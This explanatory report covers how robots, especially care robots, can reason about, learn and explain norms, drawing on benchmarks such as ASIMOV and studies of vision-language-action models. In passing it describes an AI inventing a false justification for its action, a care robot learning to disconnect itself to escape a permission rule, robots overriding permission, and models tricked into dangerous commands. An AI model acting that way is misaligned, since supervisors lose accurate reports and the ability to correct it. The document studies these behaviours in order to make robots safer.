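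The fallback action has to fit what the robot is doing when the gate blocks a movement. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alternatives to stopping, including holding a load steady, retreating under control, putting the load down and handing over to a person. For the care robot, the choices might look like this.

| When the gate intervenes | What a sudden stop would do | A better fallback |
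|---|---|---|
| The arm is holding a full glass above the patient | Leave the glass over the patient's face, or spill it | Draw back slowly and put the glass on the bedside table |
| The robot is halfway through turning the patient over | Leave the patient stuck on one side | Keep supporting their weight and lower them gently |
| Someone is walking close behind the robot | Make them run into it | Slow down gradually and give a warning |
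| The robot is holding out the wrong tablet | Leave the tablet within reach | Keep hold of the tablet and withdraw the arm |

SafeGate forbids all further movement after a halt, which rules out every fallback in the table. A gate should instead allow a few movements that the designer has tested as fallbacks.

Each fallback works only under certain conditions. Gao and colleagues note that a robot needs a suitable surface and a clear path to it to put down a mug. If books cover the bedside table, a robot carrying a glass may discover this only when it urgently needs to put the glass down. It should therefore find a place for the glass before picking it up, and keep checking that the place is free while carrying it.

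*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes four fallbacks, each used if the one before it fails. The robot first tries a safe stop, then backs up to the last position from which it had a permitted action, then searches more widely for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control. The paper assumes that engineers have verified in advance that the stop is safe in every state the robot may be in. That is a strong assumption for a robot that lifts people, so a care robot should choose its first fallback according to what or whom it is carrying. In the medicine case, remote control would fail as well because the connection is down, so the robot would need a local alternative, such as an alarm that wakes a neighbour.

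The paper also recommends reporting how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't very useful. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting repeated attempts to recover, which can also do harm because each one adds contact, wear and delay. If the care robot has twice failed to lower the patient gently, it should hold them steady and call for help before trying a third time.

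## Changing course during a task and accounting for it afterwards

In 2019, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh waited at a street corner for the crossing light, as its designers intended. It was blocking the curb cut, the ramp between the road and the pavement, and a student in a wheelchair coming the other way could not get off the street. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that if a robot has no norm about blocking people, its designers can correct it only after the fact, which may be too late. The plan to wait at the corner was harmless until the student arrived, so a check before the trip would probably have approved it.

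The robot's own work can also create a hazard, as Lu and colleagues stress. In an example from *EMBGuard* (2026), wiping a sink is risky while there is a blender in it, so the robot has to lift the blender out first. A check for such hazards has to examine the current state just before each action. *GuardianBench* (2026) tests only whether a model correctly decides to carry out or refuse an instruction before anything moves. It leaves dangers that develop during a task to other benchmarks, so a robot could do well on it and still wipe the sink without removing the blender.

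SafeGate's task contracts run tests between actions, but a violation only halts the robot. Changing the rest of the task would often be better.

### Rewriting the task list

Suppose the care robot has decided to give the painkiller without permission. Its list of actions might be to fetch the box, take out one tablet, fill a glass, go to the bed and hand over the tablet. If the wireless connection returns while the glass is filling, the robot can insert a call to the supervisor before the last action and leave the rest unchanged. If the patient starts to choke, it should abandon the list and get help.

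A robot that changes its list too readily is not much use either. Slavkovik and colleagues recall an old example in which a household robot agrees to bring a beer but never does, then explains that it decided to do something else. The owner sends it back to the manufacturer for its lack of commitment.

*Moral Rebel Agents*, published in September 2026, measures the trade-offs between these considerations in a simulated rescue. Five people are waiting on a 20-by-20 grid, and a user assigns a vehicle one of them. The vehicle must pick up each person within 45 time units and deliver them to a safe place, and it can carry two people at once. Entering any of the grid's five square hazard zones breaks a norm. The paper compares five agents that share a planner and differ only in their rules for changing the task list.

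| Agent | Avoids hazard zones | Makes detours for other people | Protects the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |
| Deontic | Yes | No | No |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When another person is within five cells, the dutiful agent considers a detour. It accepts only if

allowed ∧ assigned task still achievable ∧ U(after) > U(now)

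The agent checks three conditions before making a detour to pick up another person. That person must not be in a hazard zone, and the vehicle must still be able to reach the assigned person before the deadline. The third condition depends on the utility U, which adds 100 points for each person delivered and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, along with the time spent and any exposure to hazards. If all three conditions for the detour hold, the agent puts "go to this person" and "pick them up" at the front of its list and rebuilds the rest.

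The utilitarian-deontic agent uses the same rule without the middle condition. In the paper's example, the user assigns it to fetch John. On the way, it passes near Sheila, goes to fetch her, and misses John's deadline. The dutiful agent continues to John and then picks up Max, who is close to the route back.

Utility alone does not prevent John's death because the agent calculates it only up to the pick-up. Collecting someone four cells away adds 50 points and subtracts about 4 for time, so the detour looks worthwhile. If John dies 20 steps later, the calculation does not include his death. The middle condition makes the agent look further ahead, at least for the one person it has promised to rescue.

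### What it cost to keep the norm

Each agent ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In one, moving into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still broke the norm.

| Agent | Assigned rescues completed when hazards cost time | Assigned rescues completed when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
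| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The amoral agent did worse in the first column only because hazards slowed it down, not because norms make a robot better at its job. When hazards no longer slowed it, it completed every assigned rescue. The other two agents' completion rate was about 19 percentage points lower because they kept the norm.

Most of those 19 points probably come from people inside the hazard zones. Five zones of 16 cells each, placed at random with some overlap, cover about 18% of the grid, and agents that follow the norm will not enter them to rescue anyone. The simulated hazards never injure the vehicle or its passengers, so in the second condition the norm prevented no harm that the simulator could record. A real fire or flood might justify the rule, but people there are also most in need of rescue. Before copying such a norm, a designer should work out who would be safer under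 it and who would be left without help.

The benefit of commitment is clearer. Without the time penalty, the utilitarian-deontic agent completed 50.7% of its assigned rescues, 30 percentage points below the dutiful agent's rate. The dutiful agent also rescued more people overall, averaging 1.54 per scenario compared with 1.36. Neither agent entered a hazard zone.

These results come from a grid world with repair rules that the researchers wrote by hand for this one task. A care robot would need different rules. The dutiful agent could also make only one extra rescue per mission, so the simulation did not test what happens when one good reason for a detour follows another.

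The dutiful rule has a weakness that doesn't show up in the simulation, where every task is to save a life. Suppose someone tells the care robot to bring tea while it is hot, and on the way the robot finds another resident on the floor. Stopping to help would let the tea go cold and so fail the assigned task, which the rule forbids. The robot should keep to its assigned task when switching would bring only a small improvement, but abandon it to prevent a much worse harm. It should then tell whoever is waiting for the tea.

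*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes a similar tradeoff in Lu and colleagues' tests on household tasks, where prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but reduced the number of tasks they completed.

### A guilt variable that only rises

Some harm will still happen, and the robot should then behave differently. Ronald Arkin's ethical adaptor, which works alongside his ethical governor, restricts the robot after a bad result. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes a variable called guilt but makes clear that the robot does not feel any.

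1. Before an action, the governor estimates how much harm it will do to bystanders and buildings.
2. Afterwards, the robot compares the estimate with the harm that its sensors or people nearby report.
3. If the real harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set amount, the adaptor raises the guilt variable. Criticism from an operator raises it too.
4. As the variable passes a series of thresholds, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum it switches off all of them until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction and takes responsibility.

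In one simulated test, a military aircraft made an attack that killed two bystanders and damaged a building, although it had calculated that no bystanders would be harmed. The adaptor counted 2 points for the deaths, 50 for underestimating them and 25 for underestimating the damage. It multiplied the total of 77 by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance, which gave 57.75 out of a maximum of 100. After a second underestimate, the variable reached 100, and the aircraft could only observe for the rest of the mission.

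The researchers chose these numbers only to demonstrate the software, but the formula's structure is open to criticism. If the aircraft had foreseen the two deaths and the mission's rules had allowed them, the deaths would have added only 1.5 points. The variable therefore mostly measures bad predictions, and the governor has to prevent the harm the robot foresees. An important mission also reduces the score, which is hard to justify because the prediction was just as wrong.

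Like the governor's default of inaction, a restriction that only tightens suits an armed aircraft better than a care robot, which can hurt people by doing less. If each spilled drink adds 2 points and the robot spills one every two weeks, it reaches the maximum after 100 weeks and stops helping altogether, no matter how many drinks it has delivered safely. The aircraft gets a review when it returns from its mission, but a care robot's work has no natural end at which to hold one.

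Adding everything into one total makes this worse. Arkin and his co-authors describe guilt as being about a particular act, but in their design every mishap counts towards the same limit. In a care robot, spilling tea could count towards switching off its ability to turn the patient over. A better design would keep a separate total for each ability, let a total fall after a review or a long run of good results, and never switch off the ability to call for help.

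The adaptor also leaves the cause of the harm in place. Arkin and his colleagues planned a component that would examine what had gone wrong and could add new prohibitions, but they had not built it. Until someone corrects the robot's predictions, it is no less likely to make another mistake, though that mistake may be smaller. Arkin later wrote in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that he hoped to extend the work to compassion, empathy and remorse in robots that care for children or old people.

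### Learning which action to avoid

A more precise method records how often each action breaks a norm in each situation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes one such agent, developed by Emery Neufeld. The agent learns by trial and error, keeping separate estimates of the reward and the violations each action will lead to. It discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

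With this method, the care robot could learn to bring drinks without carrying a full glass over the bed. The estimate could also fall again if the robot learned to carry the glass more steadily. But learning by trial and error involves many violations, so most of it has to happen in simulation. Changing the norms can also be slow. According to AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), one earlier method that penalised violations during training needed retraining whenever someone updated a norm.

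A robot should not learn to avoid every kind of violation. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare two driverless taxis that break the speed limit. The authorities should sanction the one that speeds on an empty road to save time, but waive the fine for the one carrying a passenger in a medical emergency. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues would also punish deliberate violations made in protest against a bad norm, but log them as a sign that the norm may need reform.

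Giving one dose during an outage resembles the second taxi. If the supervisor treated it as an error and restricted the robot, the patient would go without relief in the next outage. If the same exception came up every month, the permission rule would probably need an emergency clause. To tell these cases apart, the supervisor has to know why the robot acted.

### Real reasons and invented ones

The same paper on disobedience distinguishes three ways to answer for a violation. An explanation describes how the violation came about, a justification gives reasons it does not deserve a sanction, and an excuse shows that the agent could not have complied. According to a survey quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a justification shows why a decision was good but may not describe how the system made it.

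That gap makes it possible to invent justifications. Suppose the care robot adds moral value and ordinary utility into one score, and one night its low battery tips the score towards waiting. In the morning, the supervisor asks why the patient got no painkiller. A language model that writes the robot's answers might reply that the robot had no permission, which is a respectable reason but not why the robot waited. The next time the connection fails, the battery may be full, and the robot will then hand over the painkiller, surprising a supervisor who believed the answer.

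Such answers could be persuasive, because justifications can restore people's trust in a robot. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports this finding. Its experiments did not compare true justifications with false ones, but listeners who cannot see the robot's records have no obvious way to tell them apart.

Arnold and colleagues therefore require an explanation to describe the process that actually produced the action. They call it manipulative for a robot to say it was only trying to help if nothing in its software represents helping. For the medicine case, a useful record might contain the following.

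| What the robot records at the time | What the supervisor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The signs of pain it detected, and how certain it was | Whether the patient was really in severe pain |
| Each attempt to call, and the result | Whether it could have asked for permission |
| The options it considered, the norms each would break, and their scores | Why it did not wait, and whether the battery mattered |
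| Any change to the task list, and what prompted it | Why it did something other than what it had planned |

The trace that the Action Manager keeps in DIARC would supply part of this.

People rarely want the whole record. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that someone who asks why a vehicle took one road wants to know why it did not take another. A full answer can be long even for a trivial act. In an example from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), explaining why an agent fetched its own card before getting coffee takes six beliefs, desires and preferences.

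Arnold and colleagues built a system that answers such questions and demonstrated it with a simulated robot in a shop. The robot has to leave with as many items as it can but must never shoplift, and the rule against shoplifting takes priority. The shop sells a watch and a pair of glasses, and the robot can afford only one, so it buys the glasses. When someone asks why something happened, the system answers in three steps.

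1. It checks whether the thing happened at all. If someone asks why the robot bought nothing, it answers that the robot did buy something.
2. It checks whether anything else was possible. The robot could not have bought both items, so that is the answer to why it did not.
3. Otherwise, it finds the best course of action in which the thing would not have happened, and compares the broken rules. The robot could have left with both items, but only by stealing one.

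The planner chose the robot's actions by comparing broken rules in the same way, so the third answer closely reflects the real reason. The listener can then ask for details, which keeps the first answer short. However, the system assumes that the robot can observe everything and predict exactly what each action will do. It also can process only questions in certain forms.

A person can use the same dialogue to change the robot's rules, by asking what it would do without one of them and then telling it to make the change. This makes the robot easy to correct, but in a home, the ability to change rules would have to be limited to people with the right authority. Otherwise, a patient in pain could tell the robot to drop the permission rule.

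### Explaining why the taxi turned round

A learned controller has no explicit list of rules that could explain its actions. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds a separate module that both restricts such a controller and explains the restriction. Before each move, the module works out what would be true after every available action and counts the norm violations. The controller may choose only from the actions with the fewest violations. If several actions are tied and all of them violate a norm, the module can compare the values behind those norms.

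In one example, a simulated taxi has a passenger who wants to go east to a hotel. When a hurricane arrives, the taxi heads west towards a shelter, and the passenger demands to know why.

The module first lists the facts and the norms that applied. A hurricane counts as an emergency, and in an emergency the taxi must be somewhere safe or on its way there. It must also take its passenger to the destination. Going west breaks three norms, because the taxi is not yet safe, is not at the hotel and is moving away from the hotel. Going east also breaks three, because the taxi would be moving away from the shelter instead of the hotel. Since the counts are equal, the module explains the choice by the value each direction serves. Going east serves duty and going west serves safety, which ranks higher.

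The explanation accurately reflects the decision because the module builds it from the same reasoning that ruled out the other actions. A language model could make the wording friendlier, as long as it added no new reasons.

In 100 test runs, the restriction itself reduced the share of passengers that the taxi delivered from 98% to 55%, partly because the taxi sometimes waited at a safe place until the run ended. The average number of violations fell from about 20 to 14 per run. The norms are meant to prevent some of the lost deliveries, since a taxi should not drive to a hotel through a hurricane, but a designer would want to know how many passengers could have travelled safely after the storm.

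The module's explanation covers only why actions were ruled out, so it fully accounts for the robot's choice only when one action remains. If more than one remains, the learned controller selects among them, and the module cannot explain that selection. Neufeld and van Berkel also leave for future work the case of an agent that breaks one norm now to avoid breaking more later. For example, the care robot might wake the patient early to prevent a missed dose.

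A robot can faithfully explain a decision that it based on a mistaken belief. If the care robot mistook a grimace at a bad dream for severe pain, its record would still correctly give the reasons for its bad decision. The supervisor could then see that the robot had gone wrong in recognising pain, and would not need to change the rule about permission.

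## Putting norms inside a learned control model

The module that explained why the taxi turned round could count violations because the taxi had a short list of moves to compare. A vision-language-action model such as OpenVLA produces neither such a list nor a plan to check, but a designer can still influence it at five points.

| Point | What the designer can change | In the medicine case |
|---|---|---|
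| Training data | The recordings the network learns from | Add recordings in which the robot leaves the tablets alone until someone agrees |
| Training objective | What earns a reward or a penalty | Penalise handing over medicine without permission |
| Written instructions | The text that accompanies each request | Add a rule about permission |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model writes down its next step before moving | Stop the robot if it writes "hand over the tablet" |
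| Output | The commands on their way to the motors | Limit how fast the glass approaches the patient |

Safety filters such as AEGIS work on the model's output. Written rules help only if the model can understand them, and Chang and colleagues note that vision-language-action models understand little beyond short commands. The designer therefore has to rely on training to put norms inside many of these models.

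### What the recordings teach

Chang and colleagues tested vision-language-action models trained on robot recordings. These recordings contain no refusals, so a model can't learn from them to decline a command it is able to carry out.

The researchers ran eight such models in the 91 hazardous household scenes they had used for the general-purpose models. These models cannot refuse in words, so the researchers looked for inaction, which they defined as the gripper staying within 3 centimetres of its starting point and touching nothing. Only the original OpenVLA did this, in 4.4% of episodes. It also failed every harmless task, so its inaction was probably not a response to the hazard.

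Three of the eight were copies of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 that the researchers had trained further on harmless tasks with the same kinds of objects.

| Model | Caused harm before the extra training | Caused harm after it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% |

All three models became better at harmless tasks but more dangerous in hazardous scenes. The new recordings showed babies and pets only with harmless objects, so a model could learn from them how to put an object next to a baby, but not when to leave it where it was.

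A designer could add pairs of recordings to the training data. In one, the robot puts a tissue box on a cold stove; in the other, the burner is lit and the robot keeps its arm still. Both are necessary, because a model trained only on recordings of robots freezing near babies may also freeze when a parent asks it to pass the baby's blanket. Chang and colleagues did not test this remedy.

In testing, a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety caused harm in 20.9% of episodes, slightly more than the original. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) argues that making models larger is not enough for them to understand physical safety, and that they need targeted training on situations robots face. The π0.5 result suggests that even targeted training may not carry over to other hazards.

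### Penalising harm during training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Safety-constrained training adds a separate cost, for example 1 point for each collision, and totals it over the task. The aim is then to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit the designer allows. The usual method combines the two into one score, reward − λ × (cost − d). During training, the weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. SafeVLA is a well-known example of such training for vision-language-action models.

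The limit applies to an average, so if d is 0.1, a robot that bumps into its patient in one task out of ten still meets the limit. The cost also treats all collisions alike unless someone weights them differently, so knocking over a vase could count as much as hitting a person. Hu and colleagues object that such training makes safety a soft objective and leaves the robot with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while it works.

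*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that these penalties can also make a robot too cautious while still leaving some violations. Its method trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. When the network estimates that the robot is well within the safe region, training rewards progress on the task. Near the edge of that region, training rewards only getting back to safety, so the model never learns to accept some danger in exchange for progress. Compared with SafeVLA, the method reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% across five benchmarks and raised the task success rate by 13 percentage points.

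These are large gains, but a good part of the safety cost remained. The training signal may also miss some hazards. ShieldVLA avoids having people label every image by using a vision-language model to score safety against a written rubric. If that model scores a medicine bottle beside a baby as safe, training will not discourage the robot from putting one there.

Trial and error is also risky on a physical robot. Li and colleagues point out that a language model's mistakes during training are only text, whereas a robot's can hurt someone, and that each physical trial is expensive. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the practice into a video world model that also predicts the safety cost of each action, so the robot can make mistakes without spilling real water. But if the world model wrongly predicts that a tilted glass will not spill, the robot will learn to tilt it.

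### Ranking violations before reward

As with any combined score, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes an agent, π-NoCCHIO, that avoids this problem. Like Emery Neufeld's agent, it estimates reward and violations separately, but it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

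In the thesis's example, a driverless taxi is about to pick up a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h. Stopping on the road is forbidden, and there is a car park nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent discards stopping and speeding, then chooses 50 km/h over 30. If it instead subtracted 30 points per violation, stopping would score 70 and the agent would choose it. A penalty of 50 would prevent that, but a case where a violation earned more reward would need a larger penalty.

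The thesis adds a tolerance so that this strict ranking doesn't sacrifice too much reward to avoid a trivial violation. Suppose one action has 0 expected violations and a reward of 10, a second has 0.2 and 15, and a third has 1 and 20. Under the strict ranking, the robot selects the first. With a tolerance of 0.3, the second is also eligible, and the robot selects it for its higher reward.

An expected 0.2 violations can mean a one-in-five chance of breaking a norm. That may be acceptable for a norm about bringing tea on time, but not for one about preventing overdoses. The agent can keep a separate estimate for each norm, so a designer could tolerate some risk of lateness but no risk of an overdose.

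### Who decides that a norm applies

π-NoCCHIO learns to predict violations from a component called the judge, which decides after each action whether the agent broke a norm. The judge contains an "avatar" for each party with an interest in the agent's behaviour, and each avatar can give reasons for or against applying a norm.

Suppose the taxi has stopped on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi. The police's avatar replies that a car park within 40 metres has free spaces. This defeats the exception, so the judge records a violation. In the medicine case, the patient's avatar could argue that severe pain suspends the permission rule, and the supervisor's avatar could reply that nobody knows when the patient took the last dose.

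After training, engineers can remove the avatars, which keeps each party's reasons private. After an accident, investigators can reconnect them to find out which norms applied at the time. This gives a clue to why the agent acted as it did but does not show how the network calculated its estimates.

A person can still switch a norm on or off after training, because the agent has practised under both conditions. If the care robot's supervisor knew the connection would be down for maintenance, they could suspend the permission rule for that night. Adding a new norm requires more training. The thesis also warns that attackers could target these switches, and suggests making the most sensitive norms impossible to override.

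The thesis also examines norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to exploit loopholes in its norms, for example by creating the conditions under which a norm no longer applies. If a lost connection suspended the permission rule and the care robot earned a reward for relieving pain, it might learn to disconnect itself.

### Duties derived from reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) keeps the norms outside the learned network and uses them to determine what the network is allowed to do. A simulated robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. It might push people off as it crosses, and anyone in the water will drown unless the robot rescues them.

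The robot works from a short list of reasons.

1. If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
2. If someone is in the water, rescue them.
3. If it cannot do both, follow whichever duty ranks higher.

A "shield" enforces the prohibition by removing any action that would push someone off the bridge. Because the shield can only block actions, it cannot make the robot go to the water to fulfill the duty to rescue. For that, a separate network, trained to rescue people, takes over from the one that delivers parcels.

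The robot learns its reasons from corrections. If it passes a drowning person because it has no rule about them, a "moral judge", such as a group of people responsible for the robot, tells it that it had a reason to help. The robot adds the rule and can apply it wherever someone is in the water. It can learn how to rank its reasons in the same way. A new priority is easy to add because it only changes the ranking, but a duty that calls for a new skill would still require a newly trained network.

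In Dargasz's first experiments, the robot learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. But sound reasoning can still lead to a bad action. Dargasz suggests that a robot that ranks rescue above its other duties could justifiably push one person off a bridge to save another, which is hard to accept when the water is just as deadly for both. The ranking ignores consequences and probabilities, such as how likely each person is to die, and Dargasz recognises this as a problem.

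Neither Dargasz's robot nor π-NoCCHIO is a vision-language-action model. Their software receives facts such as "someone is in the water" and chooses from a few distinct actions, whereas a robot arm can move in countless ways. A designer could have a vision-language-action model propose several movements and rank them by expected norm violations. Predicting those violations from camera images would bring back the difficulties of recognising hazards and predicting outcomes.

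### Rules written from pictures

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model receives with each request. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write the rules, because people cannot think of every household danger.

1. The process starts with an ordinary picture of a home or office, taken from recordings of robots and people at work.
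2. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator draws it in.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts and instructions. Cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dishes.
4. It writes rules that would prevent the harm, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
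5. Software merges thousands of such rules, adding one only if the list does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.

A language model can then amend each rule by inventing a case in which following it would go wrong, changing the rule to cover that case, and repeating the process. For example, Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, would stop a robot surgeon from making a cut. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

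The researchers tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which combines the altered pictures with dilemmas and with scenarios based on injury reports from US hospitals. Each question describes a situation and an instruction. The model answers whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The alignment rate is the share of answers that match people's judgments, and random answers would score about 50%.

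The researchers also asked the questions in an "adversary" mode, which imitates a model that someone has tampered with. They told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. All the rates below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
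| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two modes, and most of the improvement over 58.6% comes from the adversary mode. For a model that nobody has tampered with, the best constitution raised alignment by only 4.1 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the wording, because "undesirable" is vaguer than "violates the constitution". Processing the longest constitution, which has nearly 300,000 characters, with every request would also slow a robot down.

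Amending the rules did not always help. Five rounds of amendments raised the average for one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. A designer should therefore test each new version before a robot uses it.

Even a good rule can give the wrong result. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution had a rule protecting fragile objects. It also flagged cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Written rules have an advantage over norms stored in a network's weights because a person can find the rule responsible for an error and rewrite it.

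A constitution can also guide a second model that checks the first one's commands. One test used seven cases in which attackers had already tricked a model into giving a dangerous driving command. The second model judged five correctly without a constitution and all seven with the best constitution. It also got all seven right without a constitution when it was told to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to tell these methods apart.

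### From ASIMOV to Gemini Robotics 2

The successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, also tests whether models stay within the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how hard it may press or how far it can reach. *ARC* (2026) reports that every major model in the 2025 tests, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a violation rate of at least 30%. Jindal and colleagues got better results by training a model to reason before answering.

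Google DeepMind's current system dates from July 30, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks to people and works out the steps, and a vision-language-action model that carries them out. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the planner's safety scores next to those of its predecessor and two general-purpose models.

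| Model | Followed safety instructions | Passed the test for people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

This is a big improvement in a few months. The results also show that a general safety label can mean little, since Google had called ER 1.6 its "safest robotics model to date" before it did far worse than general-purpose models in these tests.

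Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new planner stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. The planner may still react too late, because its streaming version accepts one image a second, according to Utomo, and someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could cross the whole 1-metre zone between two images. Google DeepMind says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare, which rules out using it in the care robot in the medicine case.

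Parada also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that direct other models. It measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These abilities matter more for a robot at work than labelling an instruction undesirable, but the launch posts give no scores for them.

A robot can also fail to carry out a planner's good decision. In a test of general tasks that Utomo describes, ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating a robot remotely and 60.0% when it directed a vision-language-action model. A person can make sense of an unclear order and recover from a bad grip. The control model also has to correctly carry out orders that prevent harm, such as "keep the knife away from the patient".

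### Good answers and harmful movements

ASIMOV's original questions assess a model's answers about an instruction, so a high score does not show that a robot will move safely. The general-purpose models that Chang and colleagues tested usually identified the risk when asked, but refused far less often when they controlled the robot arm.

The gap depends partly on whether the danger is clear from the wording of the instruction. The models caused harm in 25.2% of episodes when it was, as in an order to put a knife on a baby, and in 49.7% when only the image showed the danger, as in an order to turn on a stove. A test made up of obviously cruel orders can therefore make models look safer than they are. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), for example, four of six recent models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle a harmless-sounding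 order in a dangerous scene.

Visible reasoning might narrow the gap. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a control model that can express its reasoning in ordinary language, and lists reasoning about safety before acting among the model's protections. A gate could check this reasoning and stop the robot before it moves.

The evidence so far is discouraging. When Chang and colleagues asked their models to write brief reasoning before acting, the harm rate was 41.0%, compared with 39.5% when they did not. They also sorted the harmful episodes in their main test by what the models had written.

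| What the model wrote | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the victim or the hazard | 48.7% |
| Mentioned them but showed no sign of seeing a danger | 26.2% |
| Recognised a danger and went ahead anyway | 16.3% |
| Got the victim or the hazard wrong, such as saying a lit stove was off | 8.7% |

Even if the models had written these thoughts before choosing their actions, a gate that looked for any mention of danger would have caught only about one in six of the harmful episodes. It would have done better with Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised a danger in 67.6% of its harmful episodes. A gate that compared the thoughts with the camera image could catch more, but it would need to recognise hazards itself.

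### What training a norm into the model gains and costs

A norm that a network has learned takes no extra time to apply because the robot computes its next movement as usual, whereas a filter or a simulation has to finish its own calculation before the robot can act. This is a considerable advantage for a robot that sends 50 commands a second.

Training can also cover cases that nobody has listed. Sermanet and colleagues found that constitutions written entirely from pictures could improve answers about the hospital injuries. A network that has learned from many examples of spilled hot drinks may take care with hot soup, even without a rule about soup. The failure of the safety-trained π0.5 shows that a designer cannot count on training to carry over in this way.

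The main drawback is that nobody can guarantee the robot will follow the norms. Engineers can prove that a safety filter keeps an arm away from an obstacle if its measurements are right, but they have no comparable proof for a norm spread across a vision-language-action model's weights, so they can only test it. About 3,000 runs without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 under the same conditions. At two minutes a run, this would take 100 hours. Jindal and colleagues want AI systems to meet the reliability levels that industrial safety standards set, and say that the gaps ASIMOV-2.0 revealed must be closed first.

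Inspection is difficult for the same reason. If the care robot hands over a tablet without permission, engineers can check its written rules to see whether the relevant one was missing, wrong or outranked. With a trained norm, they have to run more tests and guess at the cause from the results.

Changing the norm means retraining the network, which may alter behaviour that earlier tests covered. The 100 hours of testing would then have to be repeated. Training therefore works poorly for rules that change often, such as who may approve a dose or which rooms are private this week, and better for habits that should stay the same for every patient, such as keeping a hot cup away from someone's face.

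## Choosing, combining and testing the intervention points

Every added capacity takes time, blocks some harmless actions and gives engineers more to test, so no designer can include all of them at every stage. For each possible harm, the designer can first decide whether the robot needs to reason about norms, then find the stages where a check could work. The designer can then decide how to combine the checks and how to test them together.

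### Does the robot need moral reasoning?

Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, and that designers cannot foresee every situation in which a robot might do harm. The harm may also be emotional. A doll that cries realistically can make the toddler holding it cry. A factory robot that misunderstands a command can anger its instructor, and the anger in the instructor's voice makes the robot's speech recognition even worse. Scheutz concludes that, short of banning autonomous robots, the only way to minimise harm is to make them morally competent.

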